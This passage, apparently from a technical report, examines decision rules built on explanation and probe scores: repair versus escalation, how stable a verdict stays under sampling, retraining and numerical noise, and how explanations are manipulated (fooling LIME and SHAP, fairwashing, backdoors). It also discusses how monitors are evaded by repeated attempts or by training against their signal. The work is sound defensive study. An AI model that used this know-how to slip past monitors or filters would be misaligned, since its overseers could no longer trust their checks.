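Regenerating the step has the highest net gain but breaks 16 right answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the repair rate and the harm rate separately because methods with equal net gains can carry very different risks. If introducing a new error is much worse than leaving an old one, sampling is the better choice here, since it fixed four answers and broke none on Llama 3.1 8B. These counts are too small to establish that sampling is safe, and Goel and colleagues estimate that it makes inference about ten times as expensive.

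The results also depended on the type of error. Regenerating the step fixed seven answers and broke one when the error was in the unit, but fixed two and broke four when the error was in the base of a percentage. A system could in principle choose its response by error type, but it would need another detector to identify the type.

Regeneration also shows why a probe that triggers repairs should not be used to evaluate them. It reduced the share of problems that set off the alarm from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, without a matching improvement in the answers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for number puzzles. It counts separately how often steering keeps a solution within reach at the next step and how often the final answer is correct.

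### Repair needs more evidence than escalation

A system that abstains or escalates leaves the output unchanged, so the result depends only on which cases it selects. The score has to rank wrong answers above right ones reliably, and the threshold has to suit the current cases. A repair also depends on r and d, which AUROC does not measure. In the patient cases, the researchers could not tell from a probe's AUROC of 0.982 whether steering would correct 5 of the 79 missed hazards or all of them.

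On the maths problems, starting another step left 64 of the 90 flagged errors in place and added 14 new ones, so 78 of the 162 flagged answers were wrong afterwards. Escalating all 162 would have stopped all 90 errors, but someone would then have had to solve every problem, including the 72 whose answers were already right. That may be too much work for school maths but reasonable for urgent medical messages.

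Even a mediocre signal can be good enough for deciding which answers to withhold. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct, and its AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610. Releasing only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. No fixed steering direction raised accuracy nearly as much, although with steering every question would still have received an answer.

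To justify an automatic repair, its designers have to compare the final answers with and without it on the same cases. These must include cases the system already answered correctly, in about the proportion it will encounter, and every kind of case the repair could affect, such as the harmless messages missing from the hazard counts. The comparison also needs a control, such as a random direction of the same strength or a plain second attempt, because any disturbance will fix some answers. At strength 1, the steering direction for patient cases fixed five hazards and a random direction fixed seven. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review instead, and Roy and colleagues recommend pairing detection with abstention or retrieving more information.

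## How stable must the decision be?

Comparing answers with and without a repair is informative only if the system would treat the same cases the same way next time. It may not, because the explanation may depend on a random sample, an engineer may have retrained the model, or the server may have processed the request in a batch of a different size. Nobody intends these changes to affect the decision, but any of them can move the explanation score across the threshold.

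### Definitions of a stable explanation

The usual definitions compare explanations, not decisions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast an explanation changes as the input changes. For an input x, their local Lipschitz constant is

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 5. A search program looks for the nearby input with the highest ratio, L. For a photograph of a dog, it found an almost identical picture with nearly the same predicted probability (0.7307 versus 0.7308) but a very different saliency map. No value of L is ideal for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods.

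Another common measure is the overlap of the top-ranked features. If A and B are the k highest-ranked features in two explanations, their Jaccard distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of three features have two in common, they contain four different features in total, so the distance is 0.5. The measure does not account for the order of features within the top k or the size of their attributions.

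The Lipschitz constant has a flaw that Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to correct. If the model itself reacts strongly to a small change in the input, a faithful explanation should change too, so a high L may be the model's fault. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares x only with inputs that the model also scores similarly:

OSR(x) = average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over inputs x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ

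F is the model's raw score for the predicted class. To find such inputs, the researchers trained a small image generator for each test image. OSR ranked attribution methods in the same order for a well-trained and a badly trained model, while an older sensitivity measure ranked them differently for the two models. However, the researchers define a similar score loosely. Their examples use δ = 5, which allows the odds of the predicted class to fall by a factor of about 150 if the other scores stay the same.

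A stable explanation can also be a poor one. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, ranked second for stability and last for faithfulness. An explanation that was identical for every input would get a perfect score on all three stability measures.

### A stable verdict

None of these measures includes a threshold. The museum rule releases an answer if the largest drop is at least 0.69. The invented figures below show that the distance between two explanations can be a poor guide to whether the rule makes the same decision for both.

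| | Drops in one run | Drops in another run | Distance | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (0.1, 0.3, 4.0, 0.0) | (0.5, 0.6, 3.0, 0.4) | 1.19 | Release, release |
| Answer B | (0.0, 0.1, 0.70, 0.0) | (0.0, 0.1, 0.68, 0.0) | 0.02 | Release, withhold |

The two explanations of answer A look quite different but lead to the same verdict. The two explanations of answer B look alike but lead to different verdicts, so the user gets an answer in one run and not in the other.

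A verdict's stability also depends on which part of the explanation the rule uses. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same loan applicants. For a neural network trained on one large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. But the distance between the attribution lists almost never exceeded what the researchers' model of random disagreement would produce. Several features had similar attributions, so small changes could reorder them. A rule based on the top feature would be unreliable here, while a threshold on the size of one attribution might work well.

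The opposite can happen too. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, studied a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three age ranges, a routine simplification in data engineering. This changed the attribution to age from KernelSHAP, a sampled version of SHAP, by about 0.02 for the typical person, 59 times the change between two runs on the original data. The three most important features stayed the same for the typical person, so a rule that checked whether age was among them would seldom have reached a different verdict. But a rule that acted when age contributed more than 0.05 could have changed many verdicts. Ordinary tests of the model would have given little warning, since its AUROC fell only from 0.914 to 0.910.

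### The flip rate

The flip rate measures the stability of the verdict directly. Suppose a case has a true score s, which is the average over infinitely many runs, and each run adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation d. The rule fires when the observed score reaches the threshold t, so the noise has to be at least t − s. The probability that this happens in one run is

p = Φ((s − t)/d)

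where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Two independent runs disagree if only the first fires, which has probability p(1 − p), or if only the second does, which is equally likely. The probability of a flip is therefore

2p(1 − p)

| Distance of s above t, in standard deviations | One run fires | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
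| 1 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.003 |

The last column also applies to scores the same distance below the threshold. Half a standard deviation from the threshold, the verdict is not much more consistent than a coin toss, while at three standard deviations it is almost always the same. The same amount of noise can therefore change the verdict for one score and have almost no effect on it for another.

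For the whole system, the flip rate is the average over all cases, so it depends on how many of them lie near the threshold. A verdict flips when t falls between the scores from the two runs, which are on average 2d/√π, or about 1.13d, apart. If the scores near the threshold are spread evenly with density g, then

flip rate ≈ 1.13 · g · d

Suppose the museum rule estimates the drops from random deletions, with noise of d = 0.1, and 2% of answers have a largest drop between 0.64 and 0.74. The density in that range is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and about 2.3% of all answers would get a different verdict on a second run. Halving the noise would halve this figure. Moving the threshold to a region with fewer scores would also reduce it but would change the rule's recall and false positive rate.

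The variances of independent noise sources add. Standard deviations of 0.1 from sampling noise and 0.02 from numerical noise combine to √(0.1² + 0.02²), or about 0.102. Eliminating the numerical noise would barely help until the sampling noise is much smaller.

The acceptable flip rate also depends on how often the system repeats the check. For example, a monitor might stop an agent as soon as one step's score exceeds the threshold. If the true score is two standard deviations below the threshold, a single check stops the agent by mistake 2.3% of the time. Over 50 steps with independent noise, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or about 68%, so a flip rate that is tolerable for single answers can keep an agent from finishing most long tasks.

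### Noise from sampling

LIME and sampled SHAP run the model on random variations of the input, so a second run on the same input usually gives different attributions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n for n samples, so their standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√n. If a case is half a standard deviation from the threshold, making that distance three standard deviations requires noise six times smaller, which takes 36 times as many samples.

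The paper suggests stopping when the largest standard deviation is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test to choose the number of random variations for LIME. Both methods are designed to produce a stable explanation, but a rule depends only on which side of the threshold t the score falls. Sampling could therefore stop as soon as the estimate was, say, three standard deviations from t. Clear cases would need few samples, and the system could escalate any case that was still too close to t after a fixed maximum number of samples.

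For some inputs, features will be too close in importance to rank reliably. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested whether the order of features in SHAP explanations was statistically reliable. On a set of German credit applications, with a 5% limit on errors, for more than a quarter of the inputs it could not confirm even the top feature. The experiment used only 30 random inputs per dataset, so the exact share is uncertain.

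The amount of noise also differs between methods. In Patel's tests, the share of attribution that LIME gave to age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's did. The two methods ran with different amounts of computation, so this result is specific to the settings used, and LIME would have been less noisy with more samples.

Sampling more random feature sets does not reduce noise from other sources, such as the background dataset that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Hwang and colleagues drew a new background of 100 rows for each run. A larger background reduces this noise but takes more computation. Even with 100 rows, one run on 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, or nearly 10 seconds per explanation.

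A solution that takes less computation is to summarize the data by a few cluster centres and use these as the background. This made repeated runs agree much better with each other, but often on a different answer from the one given by the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full data by more than a reference amount in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds. The difference isn't simply an error, because changing the background changes the baseline. But a designer who chose the threshold using one background can't assume that it suits another.

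Fixing the random seed requires even fewer resources. The same input then always gives the same explanation, which helps auditors reproduce a decision. However, the score is still noisy. For a case half a standard deviation from the threshold, there is a 31% chance that the chosen seed puts it on the wrong side, and rerunning the system with that seed will never reveal the error.

A model's confidence is not a reliable reason to skip these precautions. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but several types of model showed the reverse on the large credit dataset. One likely reason is that the attributions for confident predictions were small and close together, so a little noise could reorder them.

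### Noise from retraining

Retraining can change explanations even when the predictions stay the same. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can agree on the label of every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. Suppose a lender's model scores each application from a single number x between 1 and 9 and approves it if the score is positive. The scores x and 10 − x are always positive, so every application is approved under either score, but the first rises with x and the second falls. The general proof takes an arbitrary function and shifts it by a constant in each region so that its sign matches the original label. Adding a constant does not change the gradient, so only a narrow strip around the decision boundary needs different treatment.

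This happens to some extent in ordinary training. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of neural networks that differed only in their random seed and compared their saliency maps. On the German credit data, two networks' maps for the same applicant shared on average 27% of their top five features, compared with 20% for one network's maps for two random applicants. The overlap between networks was much higher on a large census dataset, at 83%. Part of the disagreement arises because retraining can swap the roles of correlated features.

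Whether retraining or sampling matters more depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while the explanation method caused more on datasets with about 45,000. On the larger datasets, making training more consistent would therefore address the smaller source of disagreement.

Sampling noise varies from one request to the next, but all requests share the effect of retraining until the next update, so averaging repeated explanations from the current model cannot reduce retraining noise. Developers can estimate it in advance by training several versions of the model on the same data, running the decision rule on the same cases with each, and counting the verdicts that differ.

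Black and colleagues propose selective ensembles as a remedy for unstable predictions. They train several networks, have them vote, and abstain if a statistical test cannot rule out a tie between the two leading labels. At the usual 5% level, five networks are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% probability if both labels are equally likely. Ten networks are enough if at least nine agree. They found no case in which two ensembles of ten or more networks gave different labels. With 20 networks, the ensembles abstained on 16.5% of the German credit applications and on less than 4% of cases in the other six datasets.

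A system could use the same vote for sampling noise by computing ten explanations from one model and acting only if at least nine lead to the same verdict. A case three standard deviations from the threshold would nearly always pass. A case half a standard deviation away would pass about 14% of the time and otherwise go to a person. This requires ten explanations for every decision, unless the system votes only on scores near the threshold.

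### Numerical differences in serving

An activation probe has no random sampling, but its score can still vary because computers round numbers. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has no value between 256 and 258. If the computer rounds after each addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds down both times, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Servers usually process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same message can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how many other people are using the system.

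*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, published in September 2026, measured how batch size and number format affected probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters processed the same inputs under different settings. The researchers then applied the same trained probe to the activations from two runs and compared the verdicts case by case. Some probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, and others used those at a token (a word or word fragment) that the model generated afterwards.

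| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Where the text matched | Where the text diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.076% | | |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.9% |

About one verdict in 1,300 changed at the end of the prompt, where both runs still have the same text. The later changes came mostly from differences in what the model wrote. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token the two runs differed in 25% of cases.

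The same change in batch size altered only 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt. The model chooses the next token from about 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often nearly tied, while most inputs are far from the probe's threshold relative to the noise. The flip-rate formula also fits a comparison of number formats. In float16, a more precise 16-bit format, changing the batch size caused about one-eighth as much noise and altered 0.018% of verdicts, also about one-eighth as many. The two figures come from slightly different sets of models, so the match may be partly luck.

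In full 32-bit precision, changing the batch size did not alter any verdicts in 201,960 evaluations. This is strong evidence for the configurations tested, but the batches contained only 4 to 16 inputs, and larger batches may use different routines. Full precision also takes twice as much memory as a 16-bit format, so the 8-billion-parameter models no longer fitted on the GPU used for most runs.

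A verdict can correctly change when the text diverges. For example, if a monitor checks a model's answers for dangerous instructions and only one of two answers contains any, the verdicts should differ. But in this experiment the correct label depended on the review or text message, which stayed the same, so one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. More precise arithmetic in the probe would not have prevented this, because the probe's input text had changed. The paper recommends using software that gives the same results for any batch size, or at least measuring the flip rate on the actual server.

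One configuration failed completely because the activations of Gemma 3 4B exceeded the largest number that float16 can represent, and most stored values became "not a number". Under standard floating-point rules, testing whether such a value is at least t always returns false. A monitor that raises an alarm when s ≥ t would therefore never raise one, and its flip rate would be zero. A system needs to check for invalid scores before it applies the threshold.

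### Why accuracy hid the changes

The probes' accuracy would have suggested far more stable verdicts. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average. With two possible labels, each flip turns either a right verdict into a wrong one or a wrong verdict into a right one. If a and b are the numbers of these flips among n cases, then

flip rate = (a + b)/n

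change in accuracy = |a − b|/n

If 12 of 1,000 verdicts become wrong and 15 become right, 2.7% have changed, but accuracy moves by only 0.3 points. In the experiment, the changes were also almost evenly balanced between the two labels, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The change in accuracy was half the share of changed verdicts at the prompt and one ninth of it at the 20th token. AUROC was even less informative. It changed by at most 0.05 percentage points because it depends on the ranking of all cases, and most were far from the threshold.

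Balanced flips may be acceptable to an operator who cares only about the total number of errors. They matter more when a decision affects a particular person, when someone has to reproduce it later, or when one false alarm ends a long task. If any of these applies, a report on the rule should include the share of cases whose verdict changed, along with the server's batch sizes and number format.

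### Certifying stability by sampling

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) offers a statistical guarantee for a different kind of stability. It treats an explanation as a set of selected features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest attributions. If these patches are enough to produce a prediction, revealing a few more should not change it. In one example, the model recognized a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but predicted "coral reef" when three more were revealed.

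An explanation has hard stability at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. This is usually impossible to check exhaustively. In an image with 196 patches, 49 of them selected, there are already about 530,000 ways to add up to three more. Soft stability instead asks what share of these additions leaves the prediction unchanged, which Jin and colleagues call the stability rate τ. They estimate it as follows:

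1. Hide everything except the selected features, run the model and record the predicted class.
2. Choose an addition of up to r features at random, with every possible addition equally likely.
3. Run the model with these features visible and check whether the class is still the same.
4. Repeat the last two steps N times. The estimate of τ is the share of runs in which the class stayed the same.

To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples must satisfy

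N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this requires 738 runs of the model. The number does not depend on the size of the model or the image, but it rises quickly with the desired precision, to about 18,400 runs for ε = 0.01.

Fewer runs are enough if the prediction doesn't change in any of them. If the true share of harmful additions were greater than ε, the probability of missing them all in N samples would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Keeping this bound at or below δ requires N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), or 59 runs for ε = δ = 0.05. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it doesn't rule out harmful additions. Even with 299 runs, enough for ε = 0.01 at the same δ, about 5,300 of the 530,000 additions could still change the prediction.

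In experiments on image classifiers, LIME and SHAP selected features more stably than gradient-based methods did, and all the methods were more stable than random selection. The differences between methods were less clear for a language model. Averaging the model's predictions over copies of the input with random features hidden generally increased stability, with little loss of accuracy if each feature stayed visible at least half the time. Earlier certificates relied on hiding far more features. When each feature stayed visible only a quarter of the time, these certificates could guarantee stability for at most two added features, and the averaged model was less accurate.

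The certificate covers only the addition of features to a fixed selection. It does not apply if the system removes features, if the input changes, or if LIME selects different patches on a second run. It also compares the model's predictions on partly hidden inputs with each other, not with the prediction on the whole input. A selection that makes the model predict a coral reef instead of a turtle could therefore have a perfect stability rate. Because τ concerns the predicted class, it does not show whether an explanation score stays on the same side of a threshold.

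The sampling argument also works for the verdict. A designer could draw past cases at random, run the complete rule twice on each under the variations that occur in normal operation, and count how often the verdict changes. If it changed in none of 299 pairs of runs, the rate of change for such cases would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to variations that occur at random, not to the worst change someone could find by searching.

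## What changes when someone gains by moving the explanation?

If one in a million small changes to an image would flip a rule's verdict, 299 random trials have a 99.97% chance of missing all of them. A flip rate that low would be excellent if the changes came only from ordinary noise, but someone who profits from a different verdict can search for a single change that flips it.

### Who controls what

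According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), the most common attacks on explanations use altered inputs, poisoned training data, manipulated models and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). Choosing the explainer's settings or reference data is less conspicuous, since it doesn't require breaking into anything. What an attacker gains depends on who or what uses the explanation.

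| What someone controls | Gain if a person reads the explanation | Gain if a rule acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as a photo or a document that an agent retrieves | The reader looks at the wrong evidence | A bad output passes the filter, or many good ones go to review |
| The model | An auditor sees acceptable reasons for unacceptable decisions | The model passes automatic checks |
| The explainer's method, settings or reference data | The reader gets the explanation that is hardest to dispute | Scores cross the threshold although the model stays the same |
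| Only the wording of the explanation | The reader trusts a wrong answer | Nothing, unless a language model turns the text into a score |

The provider of an explanation often has a reason to shape it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan and wants to avoid a challenge can shape the explanation without falsifying it, by choosing among methods, settings, reference datasets and equally accurate models. No ground truth shows which of the resulting explanations is right. For a set of German credit applications, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different answers per applicant to the question of what change would have reversed the decision.

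The choice of reference data can change an explanation, which is easy to overlook. For a model that adds up weighted features, SHAP calculates each feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Suppose the weight on income is 0.01 per thousand euros and the applicant earns 30,000. If the people in the reference dataset earn 25,000 on average, income contributes +0.05. If they earn 40,000, it contributes −0.10. A rule that sends an application to a caseworker whenever income contributes less than −0.05 would send this one only if the second dataset were used.

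An automatic rule limits this freedom because its operator has to choose the method and the reference data before the cases arrive, and so cannot pick a convenient explanation for each applicant. But the operator can still try several reference datasets on past applications and deploy the one that sends the fewest to a caseworker. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with enough access to check the explanations should test the model's decisions directly instead. This is also good advice for an organisation that buys a system with a built-in explanation check. It can run the system on its own labelled cases and count the mistakes that get through, whoever chose the settings.

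When a person reads the explanation, an attacker can gain by changing only its wording. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who cannot change the question or the model's answer but can choose how the explanation presents a wrong answer. More than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations imitated experts by using citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Some of this trust probably did not come from the wording, since participants in the study by Palod and colleagues accepted 54% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation.

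An attacker who faces a rule only has to move one number past a threshold, which may well be easier than making a whole heatmap look right. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) distinguishes prediction-preserving attacks, which change the explanation and keep the output, from explanation-preserving attacks, which make the output wrong and keep the explanation. Earlier theoretical work on robust attribution mostly covers prediction-preserving attacks, but a filter has to withstand both. Someone whose input already produces a bad output wants the explanation to look better, while someone who turns a good output into a bad one wants the explanation to stay the same. An attacker may also want to make good outputs look suspicious to overload reviewers.

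### Why the explanation can move while the prediction stays

The prediction is the function's value at a point, and the gradient is its slope there. When the function has small, steep ripples, the slope changes a lot between nearby points while the value barely changes.

In the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.005 · sin(200x₂), with the angle in radians, the second input adds or subtracts at most 0.005. At x₂ = 0, the slope for each input is 1. At x₂ = 0.0157, the output is the same but the slope for x₂ is −1, so a change of less than 0.02 in x₂ reverses its attribution.

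If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then for any change δ to the input

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β · ‖δ‖

In the example, β is 200, so changing the input by 0.0157 could change the gradient by up to 3.14, and it changes it by 2. With β = 1, the same input change could change the gradient by at most 0.0157. High curvature allows a small input change to produce a large gradient change, but not every small input change does, so an attacker still has to find a direction in which the gradient changes and the output does not.

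Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that small changes to an image can alter the explanation of a real classifier's prediction without changing the predicted class. They altered 512 correctly classified photographs by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels per colour value. With random changes of that size, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes found by a search disrupted the ranking far more. In a picture of a truck, the attribution moved to a cloud above it. This happens partly because tiny changes to many pixels add up.

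Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency maps were correct for both the original and the altered photographs. An attacker can therefore push even a perfectly faithful explanation across a threshold.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* by choosing the resulting map in advance. Barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog gave it the explanation of a photograph of a cat, while typically changing the network's output by about 0.001. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including integrated gradients. They also proved a version of the curvature limit for changes that leave the output exactly the same. Inputs with equal output form a surface perpendicular to the gradient, so the gradient's direction can turn by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along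 it. In a network with ReLUs, this surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

Someone who controls the model has even more freedom. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but whose explanations pointed to harmless features. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial variations of a case, and these often don't resemble real data, so a model can treat them differently. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) extends the problem to gradients with a theorem. Real data occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, and the model's slopes in directions leading out of this region can take any value without affecting its outputs inside it.

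Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no explanation computed only from a model's outputs can certify that the model reasons about different groups in the same way. Their proof assumes that the model's owner can make it behave well on the auditor's queries and badly elsewhere. This is much harder when the auditor uses real cases mixed in with ordinary traffic. Operators who trained the model themselves usually have no reason to make it evade their own runtime rule, so for such rules the threat arises mainly when the model comes from someone else.

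### Lowering the curvature

Since the limit is proportional to the curvature, reducing the curvature is an obvious defence. Sarpong and Commey call a bound of this kind the mathematical fix. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve, log(1 + eᵏˣ)/k, replaces each ReLU. A smaller k makes the bend gentler. This method takes one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad protects about as well but repeats both passes for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. However, the explanation from the smoothed network describes that copy, not the model that produced the output.

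*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) instead changes how the model learns by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If the loss has curvature c in some direction, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. When ηc exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. Training can therefore settle at curvatures up to 20 with a learning rate of 0.1, but only up to 4 with a rate of 0.5. This curvature describes how the loss responds to the model's weights, while an attribution depends on the response to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, lower curvature with respect to the weights also leads to lower curvature with respect to the inputs.

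The table gives their results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer on a ten-class image dataset. Sensitivity is the largest change in the gradient's direction that a search found for an image, minus a penalty if the output also changed. It ranges from 0 to about 2.

| Training method | Accuracy: convolutional, transformer | Sensitivity: convolutional, transformer | Training cost |
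|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77%, 67% | 0.61, 0.11 | Standard |
| Larger learning rate | 83%, 73% | 0.10, 0.07 | Standard |
| Explicit penalty on gradients | 84%, 74% | 0.11, 0.08 | About 4 times |
| Training on altered images | 78%, 68% | 0.21, 0.08 | Extra passes |
| Smoothing after training | 10%, 59% | 0.00, 0.06 | Standard |

A larger learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty with roughly a quarter of the computation. For the convolutional network, it reduced the turn in the gradient from about 36 degrees to about 6. At the setting in the bottom row, the smoothed copy of the convolutional network had perfectly stable gradients but classified images no better than chance.

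Even the good results are not guarantees, because they are averages over images (mean 0.10, spread ±0.2), and an attacker who can choose the image will pick a sensitive one. A better search might also find larger changes.

Some explanations of transformers use attention weights instead of gradients, and the same remedy can make these explanations easier to manipulate. A token's attention weights add up to 1, and their entropy measures how evenly they are spread. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that an attacker can shift the weights further when the entropy can fall lower. If two weights always stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible shift is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. If they can reach 0 and 1, the largest distance is 1.41. Larger learning rates allow lower entropy, so they make attention easier to shift. An attention formula whose weights need not add up to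 1 resolved the conflict in some experiments, but developers who adopt it cannot reuse existing pretrained model weights.

### Certifying individual pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a proof for each pixel instead of a search for attacks. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.15 to the image.
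2. Compute the heatmap, label the top K% of pixels "important" and label the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count the labels for each pixel.
4. Certify a pixel's more common label if a statistical test shows that its probability exceeds τ = 0.75. Otherwise, abstain on that pixel.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified labels then survive any change to the image of total size less than

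R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the two clouds largely overlap. A label with a probability of 0.75 cannot lose its majority until the shift reaches R.

This radius is very small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.10 spread evenly over them alters each by less than a tenth of a level on a 256-level scale. The experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels in every value, which is about 120 times as large. More noise would increase the radius but make the heatmaps less stable, so the method would certify fewer pixels.

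Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on 100 confidently classified photographs. At the level of input pixels, the most robust were RISE, which measures the effect of random masks, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the layers. Integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. A map can have a high certified share without being useful. When the researchers applied plain gradients to the last layer of one network, they could certify much of the map, but it showed an almost constant grid pattern that located objects no better than chance.

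A rule that uses these labels has to allow for pixels without a certified label. Suppose a rule releases a finding if at least 60% of the important pixels lie in the chest. In one radiograph, 600 pixels inside the chest and 200 outside are certified as important, and another 100 on each side have no certified label. In the worst case, the uncertain pixels inside are unimportant and those outside are important. The share is then 600/900, or 67%, so the uncertain pixels can't change the verdict. With a threshold of 70% they could, because the share could be anywhere from 67% to 78%. The system also has to compute 100 heatmaps for this one decision.

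### Combining SHAP and LIME

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment by Slack and colleagues on data about defendants' risk of reoffending. The deception worked better the more accurately the model could recognize artificial cases, as measured by F1 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). LIME resisted the deception until F1 reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP deteriorated gradually from about 0.5. When the researchers multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, the combination resisted until about 0.75 and then deteriorated gradually.

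They acknowledge that they tested the combination only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP, not against one designed to fool the combination itself. Because the combination multiplies the two values, a feature with a LIME value of 0.6 and a SHAP value of 0 scores 0, so an attacker may only have to hide the feature completely from one of the two methods. An attacker who knows about a defence can attack it directly, an issue that Dombrowski and colleagues also raise about smoothing.

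### Selection without an attacker

A score can also mislead when nobody intends it to. Suppose a system writes 16 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest explanation score, and that the score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise:

s = q + e

If quality q and noise e are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score s has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average only half of the winning score is quality, which puts the winner's true quality 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

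Without noise in the score, the winner would have been 1.77 above average. The noise therefore lowers the winner's true quality by 0.52, and the score overstates that quality by 1.25. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of quality, the winner appears to be 3.95 above average but is truly 0.79 above. In both cases, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers is still better than choosing one at random, but this depends on the noise being independent of quality. If a few very bad answers reliably get high scores, adding candidates makes the system more likely to choose one of them.

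Someone can exploit a filter's noise by trying repeatedly. If noise lets a bad output through 5% of the time, a person who submits 16 independent variations has a 56% chance of getting at least one through, without knowing anything about the explanation method. Training a model against a monitor's signal selects more strongly, because it can favour anything that lowers the signal, whether or not the model's behaviour improves.

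### What a worst-case guarantee has to cover

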